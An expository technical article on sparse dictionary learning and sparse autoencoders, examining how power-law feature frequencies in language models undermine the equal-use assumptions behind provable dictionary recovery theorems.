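# Rare features and unequal feature frequencies in provable dictionary recovery

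## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does a recovery guarantee promise?

Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, is the task of finding a set of directions such that every data point is a combination of only a few of them. Each direction is called an atom, and the set is called the dictionary. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field put the task in its standard form in 1997. Their method, run on small patches of images, produced patterns resembling known features of the visual cortex (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015, *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*). Engineers use learned dictionaries to remove noise from images and to extract features from data. More recently, researchers studying how neural networks work internally have applied dictionary learning to language models.

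### The model y = Ax

Each sample y is a vector of d numbers. The model is

y = Ax,

where A is a matrix with d rows and m columns and x is a list of m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Column i of A, written A_i, is atom i, and has length 1. The support of a sample is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and k is the size of the support. Many versions of the model add a little noise to y. The observer sees only the samples y and knows neither A nor x. When m is larger than d the dictionary is overcomplete, and this is the usual case.

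The activation frequency of atom i, written p_i, is the probability that atom i belongs to the support of a random sample. The frequencies of all m atoms add up to the average support size, so when k is fixed, some atoms can be active more often only if others are active less often.

A case small enough to draw has d = 2, m = 3 and k = 1. Take three atoms in the plane:

A_1 = (1, 0), A_2 = (0.5, 0.87), A_3 = (−0.5, 0.87).

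Only one atom is active at a time, so every sample is a multiple of one atom, and the samples fall on three lines through the origin. For example, the sample (−1, 1.73) is 2·A_3, so its coefficients are x = (0, 0, 2) and its support is {3}. One sample is enough to fix the direction of its line, so here an observer can plot the samples and find the whole dictionary once each atom has appeared.

No number of samples can determine the signs or the numbering of the atoms. The sample (−1, −1.73) is both −2 times A_2 and 2 times −A_2, so A_2 and −A_2 fit the data equally well. The lines are also unlabeled, so the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary.

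In this example, codes are no longer unique at k = 2. The point (0, 1.73) equals A_2 + A_3, 2·A_2 − A_1, and 2·A_3 + A_1, so even an observer who knew the dictionary exactly could not tell which pair of atoms produced it. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates a standard condition that rules this out. Codes with k active atoms are unique if the spark of A, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, exceeds 2k. The three atoms above have spark 3, which satisfies the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

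Working algorithms need something stronger than uniqueness, and most proofs get it from incoherence. A dictionary is μ-incoherent if any two different atoms have an inner product of at most μ/√d in absolute value. In the plane above, every pair has an inner product of 0.5 in absolute value, so μ is about 0.71. To see what incoherence buys, take the inner product of a sample with atom i:

⟨A_i, y⟩ = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨A_i, A_j⟩ x_j.

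The first term is the coefficient to be found, and the sum is interference from the other active atoms. With k active atoms and coefficients of ordinary size, the interference is at most about kμ/√d. When k is well below √d/μ, the interference is small and a simple threshold picks out the active atoms. This is one reason so many theorems limit k to roughly √d.

All of this assumes that A is known. Finding x from a known A is called sparse recovery, or compressed sensing, and is hard in general but tractable for incoherent dictionaries. Finding A from a known x would be ordinary regression. When both are unknown, the problem is non-convex, so a method that only takes steps that lower the objective can stop at a wrong answer. The common heuristic estimates x with the current guess of A held fixed, then adjusts A with x held fixed, and repeats.

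### The form of a recovery theorem

For years people relied on such heuristics without proof that they found the right dictionary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) gave what its authors believed to be the first provable guarantee of its kind, for square A. Algorithms for the overcomplete case followed within about a year, including one in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013).

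The theorems in this line of work share a form. Suppose that A and the random coefficients x satisfy certain conditions. Then an algorithm that receives N independent samples returns, with probability at least 1 − ε, an estimate Â such that, after some reordering of its columns,

‖Â_i − b_i A_i‖ ≤ δ for every i from 1 to m,

where each b_i is +1 or −1. The reordering and the signs b_i are there because of the ambiguity in the plane example, which no algorithm can remove. The words "for every i" matter most for what follows. The bound is on the worst atom, and a method that finds 99% of the atoms perfectly and misses the rest has not achieved recovery in this sense. It has achieved partial recovery.

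The sample complexity is the number of samples N that suffices to recover the atoms, or that any method needs, as a function of d, m, k, δ and ε. The term always has this meaning below. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, 2010) uses it instead for the number of samples that ensures a learned dictionary represents new data about as accurately as the training data. Such a bound concerns the average representation error, and a dictionary can satisfy it without containing any true atoms.

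The conditions are of three kinds, and Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, list theirs in nearly this way:

- On the dictionary: atoms of length 1, incoherence, and often a bound on the size of A as a whole. Some papers use the restricted isometry property instead of incoherence. It requires that multiplying by A roughly preserves the length of every vector with few non-zero entries.
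- On the supports: how many atoms are active at once, how often each one is active, and how often pairs are active together.
- On the coefficient values: typically an average of zero, a variance of one, independence between the active coefficients, and a minimum size, so that an active atom is never too faint to detect.

Chatterji and Bartlett's guarantee is local, meaning that it also requires a starting guess close to the true dictionary. In an earlier version of the paper, they mistakenly claimed convergence from random starting points, and they corrected the error by adding this requirement. Other papers provide a separate first stage that finds a close enough guess.

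In each round, their algorithm uses on the order of (m/k)·log(dm/ε)/R² fresh samples, where R bounds the current error, measured as the largest error in any entry of the matrix. Each round multiplies the bound by 7/8, so about 35 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. The factor m/k is the average number of samples between appearances of an atom, because their support condition gives every atom the activation frequency k/m.

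### The sparse autoencoder

At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers, called an activation vector. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving each property its own direction and letting only a few be active at once. If so, an activation vector is a sample y = Ax. The presumed counterpart of an atom is called a feature, a direction that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The theorems apply to a language model only if such features exist. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is agnostic about whether they do.

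A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to find these directions. Its basic form, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, has two steps. The encoder computes a code z from the activation vector y:

z = ReLU(W_enc(y − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned matrix, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

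ŷ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has a column of W_dec as its direction. The columns of W_dec play the part of the atoms and z plays the part of x. Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to reduce

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. In SAE papers, L0 is the number of latents active on an input.

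Feature and latent are separate terms because a latent is only what training produced. It may match one feature, blend several, or match none. Some latents stop activating on any input during training and are called dead latents. The researcher chooses the SAE's width, which is its total number of latents, but nobody knows the number of features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A recovery theorem usually takes the number of features, m, as given.

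The SAE also differs from the algorithms with proofs in how it computes codes. Its encoder applies a single matrix multiplication and a cut-off, while classical methods solve an optimization problem for each sample. Its codes cannot be negative, whereas the coefficients in the theorems usually take both signs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, as a result, trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions, which is as far from incoherence as two columns can be.

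Bricken and colleagues knew that the SAE was a weak method. They tried several classical methods first, but chose the SAE because it scales to very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model cannot access. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues later trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

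### Low error without the right atoms

Training an SAE reduces reconstruction error, while a recovery theorem bounds the distance between the learned atoms and the true ones. The plane example shows that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recovery. Any two directions that are not parallel reconstruct every point in the plane exactly if both can be active at once, even if neither is one of the three atoms. Adding latents can have the same effect as allowing more of them to be active at once. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, without finding any structure.

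Researchers can measure the gap on synthetic data, where they choose the atoms themselves. The usual score is the cosine similarity between a true atom and the nearest decoder column. For vectors of length 1, the cosine determines the distance between them, so a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an error δ of about 0.32, and a cosine of 0.8 to about 0.63.

In one experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and made each active with probability 0.00625, so that samples had 20 active atoms on average. They gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the atoms. One of these was BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule across a batch of samples instead of to each one. Only 3 of the 3,200 atoms had a BatchTopK match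 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, plain TopK, recovered 99.9% of the atoms, so recovery was possible on this data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter sparsity rule, but this is a conjecture. Since every atom was equally common, the failures were not caused by some atoms being rarer than others.

A dictionary of wrong features can reconstruct data better than the true dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic data from 50 features with correlated activations, 11 of them active on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE mixed correlated features together and reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. An SAE trained with a limit of 11 found the true features.

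In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary, and the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. The runs cover 10 of the 165 combinations of settings in the planned experiment, so recovery may still occur at other settings.

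*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE's loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every sample has at most one active feature. The result assumes that the SAE is wide enough and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Even under these conditions, training may not reach that minimum.

The true atoms of a real language model are unknown, so Nelson and colleagues test whether two training runs on the same data produce the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is a weaker test than comparing with the true atoms because runs that agree may share a mistake, though if they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

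### Equal and unequal use

Most recovery theorems assume uniform use, meaning that every activation frequency p_i equals k/m, exactly or up to a constant factor. Chatterji and Bartlett assume exact equality, while Arora and colleagues allow a constant factor. But feature frequencies in language models appear to fall roughly as a power law. Under a power law with exponent s, the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to i^(−s), and Zipf's law is the case s = 1.

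Suppose there are 10,000 atoms and 5 are active in an average sample. If all atoms are equally common, each appears about once in 2,000 samples. Under Zipf's law, the most common atom appears in about half of all samples and the rarest about once in 20,000. A larger Zipf exponent widens the gap.

Recovery can require far more samples when frequencies are unequal, as the three atoms in the plane show. If each atom has frequency 1/3, then 20 samples contain all three with probability above 99.9%. If the frequencies are instead 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the third atom is still missing after 20 samples with probability 82%, and it takes nearly 700 samples to bring that below 0.1%. Reconstruction error is a poor way to detect the missing atom, because with coefficients of +1 or −1, a dictionary that contains only the first two atoms explains more than 99% of the variance.

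*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) notes that recovering the dictionary is impossible if one of its atoms appears in very few samples. A recovery theorem bounds the error of every atom, so its guarantee is limited by its bound for the rarest one, whose frequency is p_min. The question is how much of the guarantees still holds, and how many samples that requires, when p_min is far below k/m.

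## How unequal are feature frequencies in language models?

Researchers can't directly count how often a language model's features are active, because nobody has a list of the features. Instead, they train an SAE, run it over a large amount of text, and record the fraction of tokens on which each latent is non-zero. Sorting the latents from most to least common gives a rank-frequency curve. On logarithmic axes, a power law with exponent s is a straight line with slope −s.

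### Measured frequencies of latents

In their 2023 study of a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues expected to find features of many frequencies, and they trained their SAEs on billions of tokens partly to catch the rare ones. They plotted the lat
frequencies as histograms on a logarithmic scale, and many of the histograms had two peaks. In one run, the peaks lay near 1 in 10 million tokens and near 1 in 100,000. By informal inspection, almost all the latents around the higher-frequency peak were interpretable, and almost none around the lower-frequency peak were. Wider SAEs found more features, including rarer ones, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had probably not found all the features of even this small model.

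A pure power law would not produce a histogram with a peak in the middle. Under Zipf's law, each tenfold drop in frequency brings ten times as many features, so the histogram should climb steadily towards the rare end and stop abruptly at the rarest feature. The peak means the SAE has fewer rare latents than the law predicts.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. The curve is a version of Zipf's law with an offset:

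p_i ∝ 1/(i + β)^α.

For 768-dimensional activations, the size found in GPT-2 small, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The offset β flattens the top of the curve, so the most common latent fires only about twice as often as the ninth, rather than nine times as often as it would without the offset. The fit was good overall (R² = 0.982) and better between ranks 100 and 20,000 (R² = 0.996). Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicts.

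Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar shape in a larger model. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from the second layer of Gemma-2-2b over 50 million tokens, then counted how often each latent fired on 100,000 unseen tokens. The three SAEs had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token. In the middle of the ranking, the fitted slopes were between −1.00 and −1.20, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887. The wider SAEs had slightly flatter curves. In the tail, frequencies fell faster than a power law. The average squared activation of the latents, which also reflects how strongly they fire, followed a similar curve, with slopes from −1.03 to −1.27.

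These exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. A high R² is weak evidence for a power law here, because sorted frequencies always fall with rank and many other curves look nearly straight over part of their range on logarithmic axes. When a regression gives every latent equal weight, the exponent also depends heavily on where the researcher cuts off the tail. In the widest SAE, half of the 65,536 ranks lie between 32,768 and 65,536, a short stretch at the end of a logarithmic axis.

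Open SAE suites show the same wide spread. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. It gives frequency histograms for three layers, but no fitted exponents. The frequency axis runs from 1 in 10 million tokens to 1 in 10. In all three layers, the wider SAE had lower frequencies.

A newer measurement comes from dense retrievers, models that turn queries and documents into vectors for search. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three retrievers, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token. They plotted the latent frequencies for one retriever on MS MARCO, a standard search collection. The curve was roughly Zipfian, but it began with a group of very common latents, and after that group frequency fell more slowly with rank than it does for words. On the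 same collection, SPLADE, a search model trained to produce sparse codes directly, had no such group and departed from Zipf's law, so a sparse code for ordinary text need not be Zipfian. SPLADE's departure may be partly due to a training penalty that keeps its codes sparse.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the most common latents as features. He et al. try to limit latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens to less than 2% of the total, because such latents are likely to be uninterpretable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the same 10% threshold to define dense latents but treats them as features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme example, an SAE trained on a Pythia model in which about 10% of the latents fired on more than 90% of tokens. A power law with an exponent near 1 does not describe the frequencies of the most common latents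 in that SAE.

### From latents to features

A latent's frequency equals a feature's frequency only if the latent fires exactly when the feature is active. The two frequencies can differ for several reasons, most of which affect the tail of the distribution.

A sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to measure the frequencies of rare latents accurately. A latent that fires on 1 in 1,000 tokens will fire about 100 times, which is enough to measure its frequency to within about 10%. A latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens will fire once on average. If a group of latents all had exactly this frequency, about 37% of them would not fire, 37% would fire once, 18% would fire twice, and the rest would fire more often. A rank-frequency plot would omit the latents that didn't fire and show the others as a steep slope, even though all of them are equally common.

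However, sampling noise probably does not explain where the steep tail begins in Peter and Søgaard's data. Their widest SAE has 256 active latents per token, so its latent frequencies add up to 256. A strict Zipf's law starting from rank 1 would require the most common latent to fire about 22 times per token, which is impossible. If the law instead holds with frequencies capped at 1 and an exponent between 1.0 and 1.2, the rarest latent would still fire on roughly 1 token in 2,200 to 1 in 5,100, or 20 to 45 times in the sample of 100,000 tokens. The estimate is the same for all three SAEs because they have the same ratio of active latents to width. A steep fall below such a line must therefore begin among latents that fire often enough to be counted in the sample, though the sample is too small to show how far down the fall continues.

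An SAE's width and sparsity determine its average latent frequency, regardless of the language model's features. In Llama Scope, 50 latents are active per token at both widths, so the average frequency is about 1 in 660 for the narrower SAEs and 1 in 2,600 for the wider ones. Llama Scope attributes the lower frequencies in the wider SAEs to having more latents but the same number active per token.

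An SAE's limited width also cuts off the tail of the frequency curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why with a simple model. Each feature is either on or off. Missing an active feature adds 1 to the loss, while representing it adds only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. If feature i is active with probability p_i, giving it a latent reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ). An SAE with N latents therefore minimizes its loss by assigning them to the N most common features. Its frequency curve ends at rank N, even if the language model has a hundred times as many features.

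An SAE may split one feature among several latents. Some features appear to vary along a curve or surface, which Michaud and colleagues call a feature manifold. On points from a circle, they found that an SAE could keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, each with its own latent, until it had used dozens of latents. If 50 latents divide a feature of frequency 0.1 equally, without overlap, each has a frequency of 0.002, so one common feature looks like 50 rarer ones.

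In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple on-off features. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the manifold. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. On toy manifolds where vector length also varied, adding latents soon stopped improving the SAEs.

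Not every additional latent in a wider SAE is a fragment, though. In Llama Scope, a wider SAE had a latent for Brexit alone, while the closest latent in a narrower one responded to historical movements in general.

A latent's measured frequency depends on the threshold for counting it as active. In a trained SAE, interference from other features can push a latent slightly above zero when its own feature is absent. Bricken and colleagues counted every non-zero value as an activation, whereas *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used a threshold of 0.01, which gives lower frequencies on the same SAE. TopK can cause the opposite error by setting a latent's positive value to zero when enough other latents are stronger. For this reason, He and colleagues replace TopK after training with a fixed threshold, chosen to keep an average of 50 latents active. This preserves the average frequency across latents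 but can change the frequencies of individual latents.

A logarithmic plot can't show a frequency of zero, so it omits latents that never fire. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens the researcher checks. He et al. consider it satisfactory if about 10% of latents are silent over 100,000 tokens, and they note that this group includes both very rare features and training failures. A latent that is silent over 100,000 tokens could still have a frequency as high as about 3 in 100,000. To decide which latents to reset during training, Bricken et al. looked for those that had not fired in 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million tokens.

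Training an SAE could also make its latents fire at unequal rates. Ayonrinde suggests that latents which happen to fire often early in training receive more updates, become more useful, and so fire even more often. If this effect is strong, latent frequencies could be unequal even when the features are equally common.

Ayonrinde's main evidence that feature frequencies are unequal comes from Feature Choice SAEs, in which each latent fires on a preset number of tokens per batch. The SAE recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance when these numbers followed Zipf's law than when they were equal. This favors unequal features, because forcing equal use should do little harm if features are equally common. But Ayonrinde's procedure first trains an SAE without the constraint and imposes the preset numbers afterwards. If the equal-use version was also trained this way, its latents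 may already have been firing at unequal rates, and the constraint would have hurt performance for that reason alone. The experiment also compares only two distributions and does not measure an exponent.

### Rare latents that share one direction

A latent's low frequency can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues regard the ultralow-density cluster of latents around the lower peak in their histograms as an artifact of SAE training, not a property of the language model.

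In a replication on a different one-layer model, about 60% of the latents were in the cluster, firing on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens, against about 7% in the main SAE of the original study. They did not seem interpretable, and the SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well without them. Nearly all their encoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. A rank-frequency plot would show these latents as thousands of rare features, even though their encoders were close to copies of one detector with different cut-offs.

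The cause is still unclear. The same latents had decoder columns that pointed in many directions, so the latents were not exact duplicates. An SAE trained from a different random start produced a cluster with almost the same encoder direction (cosine 0.96), which suggests that the direction reflects something in the language model. But when the replication forced the SAE's weights to be perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

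One proposed explanation is that these latents are on their way to becoming dead. Their measured frequency would then depend mostly on when training stopped. This fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that more of them die with longer training. It fits the replication less well, because the cluster's frequencies drifted upwards late in training there. The same settings on a two-layer model produced fully dead latents but few with ultralow frequencies. The cluster's size therefore varies greatly between models and training setups, and the 60% figure should not be taken as typical.

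A low firing frequency is therefore not enough to show that a latent represents a rare feature. The latent should at least respond to recognizable inputs and have its own encoder direction. The power laws are fitted to all latents that fire, whether or not they meet these conditions.

### The argument from word frequencies

Word frequencies provide evidence that does not depend on SAEs. They approximately follow Zipf's law in almost all natural languages, as Berman and Stapleton (2026) note in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.08 for human text.

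Language models read tokens instead of words, but token frequencies are distributed similarly to word frequencies. *Position* (2025) shows that token frequencies in a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text, follow a Zipfian distribution with a long, sparse tail. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighboring symbols. Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law as the number of merges grows.

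Some features respond to particular words. Clavié and colleagues used a language model to classify the latents of their SAEs, then checked 500 of the labels by hand. About a third of the latents were lexical, such as one that fires on the word "bridge" whatever the context. A lexical feature of this kind is active about as often as its word appears. If a model has separate features for many individual words, those features must be about as unequal in frequency as the words are. This is a strong reason to doubt that features are used uniformly, even if SAEs measure frequencies badly.

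The argument is much weaker for other features. Most of the latents that Clavié and colleagues classified were broad topics, such as archaeology or software development, and a topic's frequency depends on how many words and documents belong to it. According to *On Extending NLP Techniques from the Categorical to the Latent Space* (2020), the words in a text as a whole follow Zipf's law, but those within a single part of speech do not, with the partial exception of verbs. Features could likewise follow a different distribution from the words that activate them.

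Nor does finding Zipf's law reveal what produced it. Imagine someone typing at random on a keyboard with V letters and a space bar, all equally likely. Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by V and divides the probability of each one by V + 1. Frequency therefore falls with rank as a power law with exponent

ln(V + 1)/ln V,

which is about 1.01 for 26 letters. The words mean nothing, yet their frequencies are close to Zipf's law. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) gives a more general explanation: the law tends to appear whenever a hidden variable spreads the probabilities of the observations over a wide range.

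Ayonrinde proposes that latent frequencies follow Zipf's law for the same reason word frequencies do, because features are the units of a model's computation just as words are the units of a sentence. Very different processes can produce the same curve, so the resemblance is weak evidence for this explanation. Synthetic benchmarks such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) use Zipfian frequencies by default, which is reasonable, but the true distribution may be different.

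### The tail of the distribution

It is fairly certain that rare features exist. Wider SAEs continue to yield interpretable latents that activate less often, and a model that distinguishes rare words must represent them somehow. Both points are hard to reconcile with the theorems' requirement that all features be used equally often, to within a small constant factor.

The exponent is much less certain. The measurements support a value near 1 for the middle ranks of latents. Ayonrinde found a steeper fall after that, as did Peter and Søgaard. Ayonrinde interprets the steep part as a failure of training, in which rarely used latents receive few updates and become rarer still. But word frequencies also fall more steeply among rarer words. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites measurements showing that many languages have two power-law ranges, which meet at a frequency of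 about 1 in 10,000. When the measurements are converted to ranks, the exponent is about 1 for the more common words and about 1.4 for the rarer ones. The steep tail of the latents could therefore partly reflect real feature frequencies, and the existing fits cannot distinguish this explanation from a failure of training.

The difference in exponent matters a lot for recovery guarantees. Suppose a model has a million features, and the feature at rank 1,000 is active on 1 in 1,000 tokens. If frequency falls with rank from there as a power law with exponent 1, the rarest feature is active on 1 in a million tokens. With an exponent of 1.2, it is active on about 1 in 4 million, and with 1.4, on about 1 in 16 million.

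In principle, the rate at which an SAE's loss falls as it gets wider could reveal the exponent. In Michaud and colleagues' model with only on-off features, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the SAE's width. But if SAEs are dividing up manifolds, the rate of decline may reflect the geometry of the manifolds instead. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the distribution of true feature frequencies is unknown.

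Even an exact exponent would not determine p_min, which also depends on where the curve ends. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports an experiment with LLaMA-2 in which the exponent can be misleading on its own. By the tenth generation of models, the number of different words in the text had halved, from 28,412 to 14,209. The exponent had fallen from 1.07 to 0.82, and this flatter curve might suggest that rare words had become relatively more common.

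Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the frequency of its rarest features is also unknown. The training data may set a rough lower limit, since a model can hardly learn a feature from text in which it never appears. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 100 billion tokens, about twelve times as many as their SAEs saw. A feature active on 1 in 10 billion tokens would appear about ten times in the language model's training data but less than once, on average, in the SAE's. Ten examples may not be enough for a language model to learn a feature, but if they are, an SAE trained on the smaller sample could not be expected to find it.

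## Where do the standard proofs need atoms to be used about equally?

The damage that unequal frequencies do to a recovery theorem depends on why its proof needs atoms to be used about equally. Equal use ensures that every atom appears in enough samples, and it keeps common atoms from masking rare ones. More samples can make up for an atom appearing too seldom, but they don't help with masking, because the rare atom contributes very little even to an exact average over all possible data.

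### What the theorems assume about supports

The strictest theorems require exactly equal frequencies. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, every coefficient is non-zero independently with the same probability θ, so p_i = θ for every atom. Chatterji and Bartlett don't require the supports to be independent, but their condition C4 fixes the frequency of every atom and of every pair:

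P(x_i ≠ 0) = k/m for every i,

P(x_i ≠ 0 and x_j ≠ 0) = k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)) for every i ≠ j.

These are the probabilities that result from choosing k of the m atoms uniformly at random.

Other theorems relax equality to p_i = Θ(k/m), meaning that p_i lies between c₁k/m and c₂k/m for constants c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on m. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* and Arora and colleagues both use this form. Zipf's law violates it because p_max/p_min equals m. Some pair of constants will fit any dictionary of fixed size, but the theorems also require k to be below "a small enough constant" times some bound, and that constant depends on c₁ and c₂. If p_max/p_min is a million, this requirement may leave no usable k.

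Arora and colleagues require the probability that atoms i and j are both active to be Θ(k²/m²), which bounds it from below as well as from above. Two features that never occur together, such as "this text is in French" and "this text is in German", violate the lower bound. *New Algorithms* bounds joint probabilities only from above, requiring that three atoms be active together with probability at most a constant times the product of their frequencies. Mutually exclusive features satisfy this bound, and so do independent features under any power law, since their joint probability equals the product. The bound on joint probabilities therefore does not require atoms to be used about equally. *New Algorithms* has a separate condition, p_i = Θ(k/m), that does require this and so rules out a power law.

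A second theorem in *New Algorithms* allows much stronger correlations between atoms, but requires k to be at most about d^(1/4). The probability that two atoms are active together may exceed the product of their frequencies by a factor of up to a small power of d. For three atoms, the factor must grow more slowly than d^(1/4). The theorem does not relax the condition on the atoms' individual frequencies.

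Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) use sum-of-squares relaxations, a family of convex approximations to hard polynomial problems. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan describe Barak et al.'s assumption as approximate independence within small groups of atoms, meaning that any ℓ atoms are active together with probability at most τ^ℓ(k/m)^ℓ for a constant τ. This bound uses the average frequency k/m instead of the atoms' own frequencies. For a single atom, it gives p_i ≤ τk/m, which permits rare atoms but not very common ones. With m = 100,000 and k = 10, an atom with frequency 0.1 is 1,000 times as common as the average, so the most common atoms in a power law would violate the assumption.

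Agarwal and co-authors published two more guarantees at about the same time as *New Algorithms*. *New Algorithms* describes the first guarantee as requiring independent ±1 coefficients. Chatterji and Bartlett say their own conditions on the coefficients are similar to those in the second guarantee. Ruetz and Schnass (2023) describe their results in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* as the first to hold when the supports are not essentially uniform.

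The table omits constant factors. Its sample counts for Agarwal and co-authors and for Barak, Kelner and Steurer are lower bounds from Arora and colleagues.

| Guarantee | Support assumption | Largest k | Stated number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* | Square A; each coefficient non-zero independently with probability k/d | √(d/log d) | d² log² d |
| *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* | p_i = Θ(k/m); upper bound on triples | The smaller of m^(2/5) and √d/(μ log d) | (m²/k² + mk²) log m + m log m log(1/δ) |
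| Agarwal and co-authors | Similar to Chatterji and Bartlett | d^(1/4) or d^(1/6), depending on the model | At least m² |
| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | Upper bounds on joint probabilities, relative to k/m | Nearly d | At least m² |
| Arora and colleagues | p_i = Θ(k/m); pairs Θ(k²/m²) | √d/(μ log d), with m at most of order d | mk per step, up to logarithms |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Exactly k/m for atoms and k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)) for pairs | √d | (m/k) log(dm/ε)/R² per round |

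None of these counts contains p_min, because the support assumptions tie it to k/m. Replacing k/m with p_min to see how a rare atom affects the counts is valid in some steps of the proofs but not in others.

### The moment statistic

To find its starting guess, Arora and colleagues' algorithm fixes two samples, u and v, and averages over the others:

B = E[⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ yyᵀ].

Here yyᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of products of the entries of y. The weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩ tends to be large when y shares an atom with u and an atom with v. If u and v share exactly one atom, samples containing that atom receive large weights, and B is largest in that atom's direction, so its leading eigenvector estimates the atom. The pairs that share exactly one atom are not known in advance, so the algorithm tests many pairs to find those where B is close to rank one, meaning that a single direction accounts for nearly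 all of it.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan expand B to show where this argument depends on the supports. Assume that the non-zero coefficients are +1 or −1 with independent random signs, and substitute y = Σ_j x_j A_j. Any product in which some coefficient appears an odd number of times averages to zero. What remains is

B = Σ_j p_j ⟨A_j, u⟩⟨A_j, v⟩ A_j A_jᵀ + terms with two different atoms.

Suppose that u and v share only atom i. Then ⟨A_i, u⟩ and ⟨A_i, v⟩ are both close to +1 or −1, and atom i contributes approximately

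p_i A_i A_iᵀ,

up to sign. This is the signal. Everything else is error. An atom j that is in neither u nor v contributes

p_j ⟨A_j, u⟩⟨A_j, v⟩ A_j A_jᵀ.

The terms with two different atoms, j and l, are proportional to the probability p_jl that both are active. One such term is p_jl ⟨A_j, u⟩⟨A_j, v⟩ A_l A_lᵀ. Incoherence makes both inner products small. Each is a sum of about k numbers with random signs and size at most μ/√d, so their product is typically no larger than about kμ²/d.

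The error terms sum to a matrix E, whose largest singular value is ‖E‖. Wedin's theorem implies that when ‖E‖ is well below p_i, the angle between the leading eigenvector of B and the true atom is at most of order ‖E‖/p_i. For each atom, Arora and colleagues need a starting guess within a small multiple of 1/log d of it, so ‖E‖ must be much smaller than p_i.

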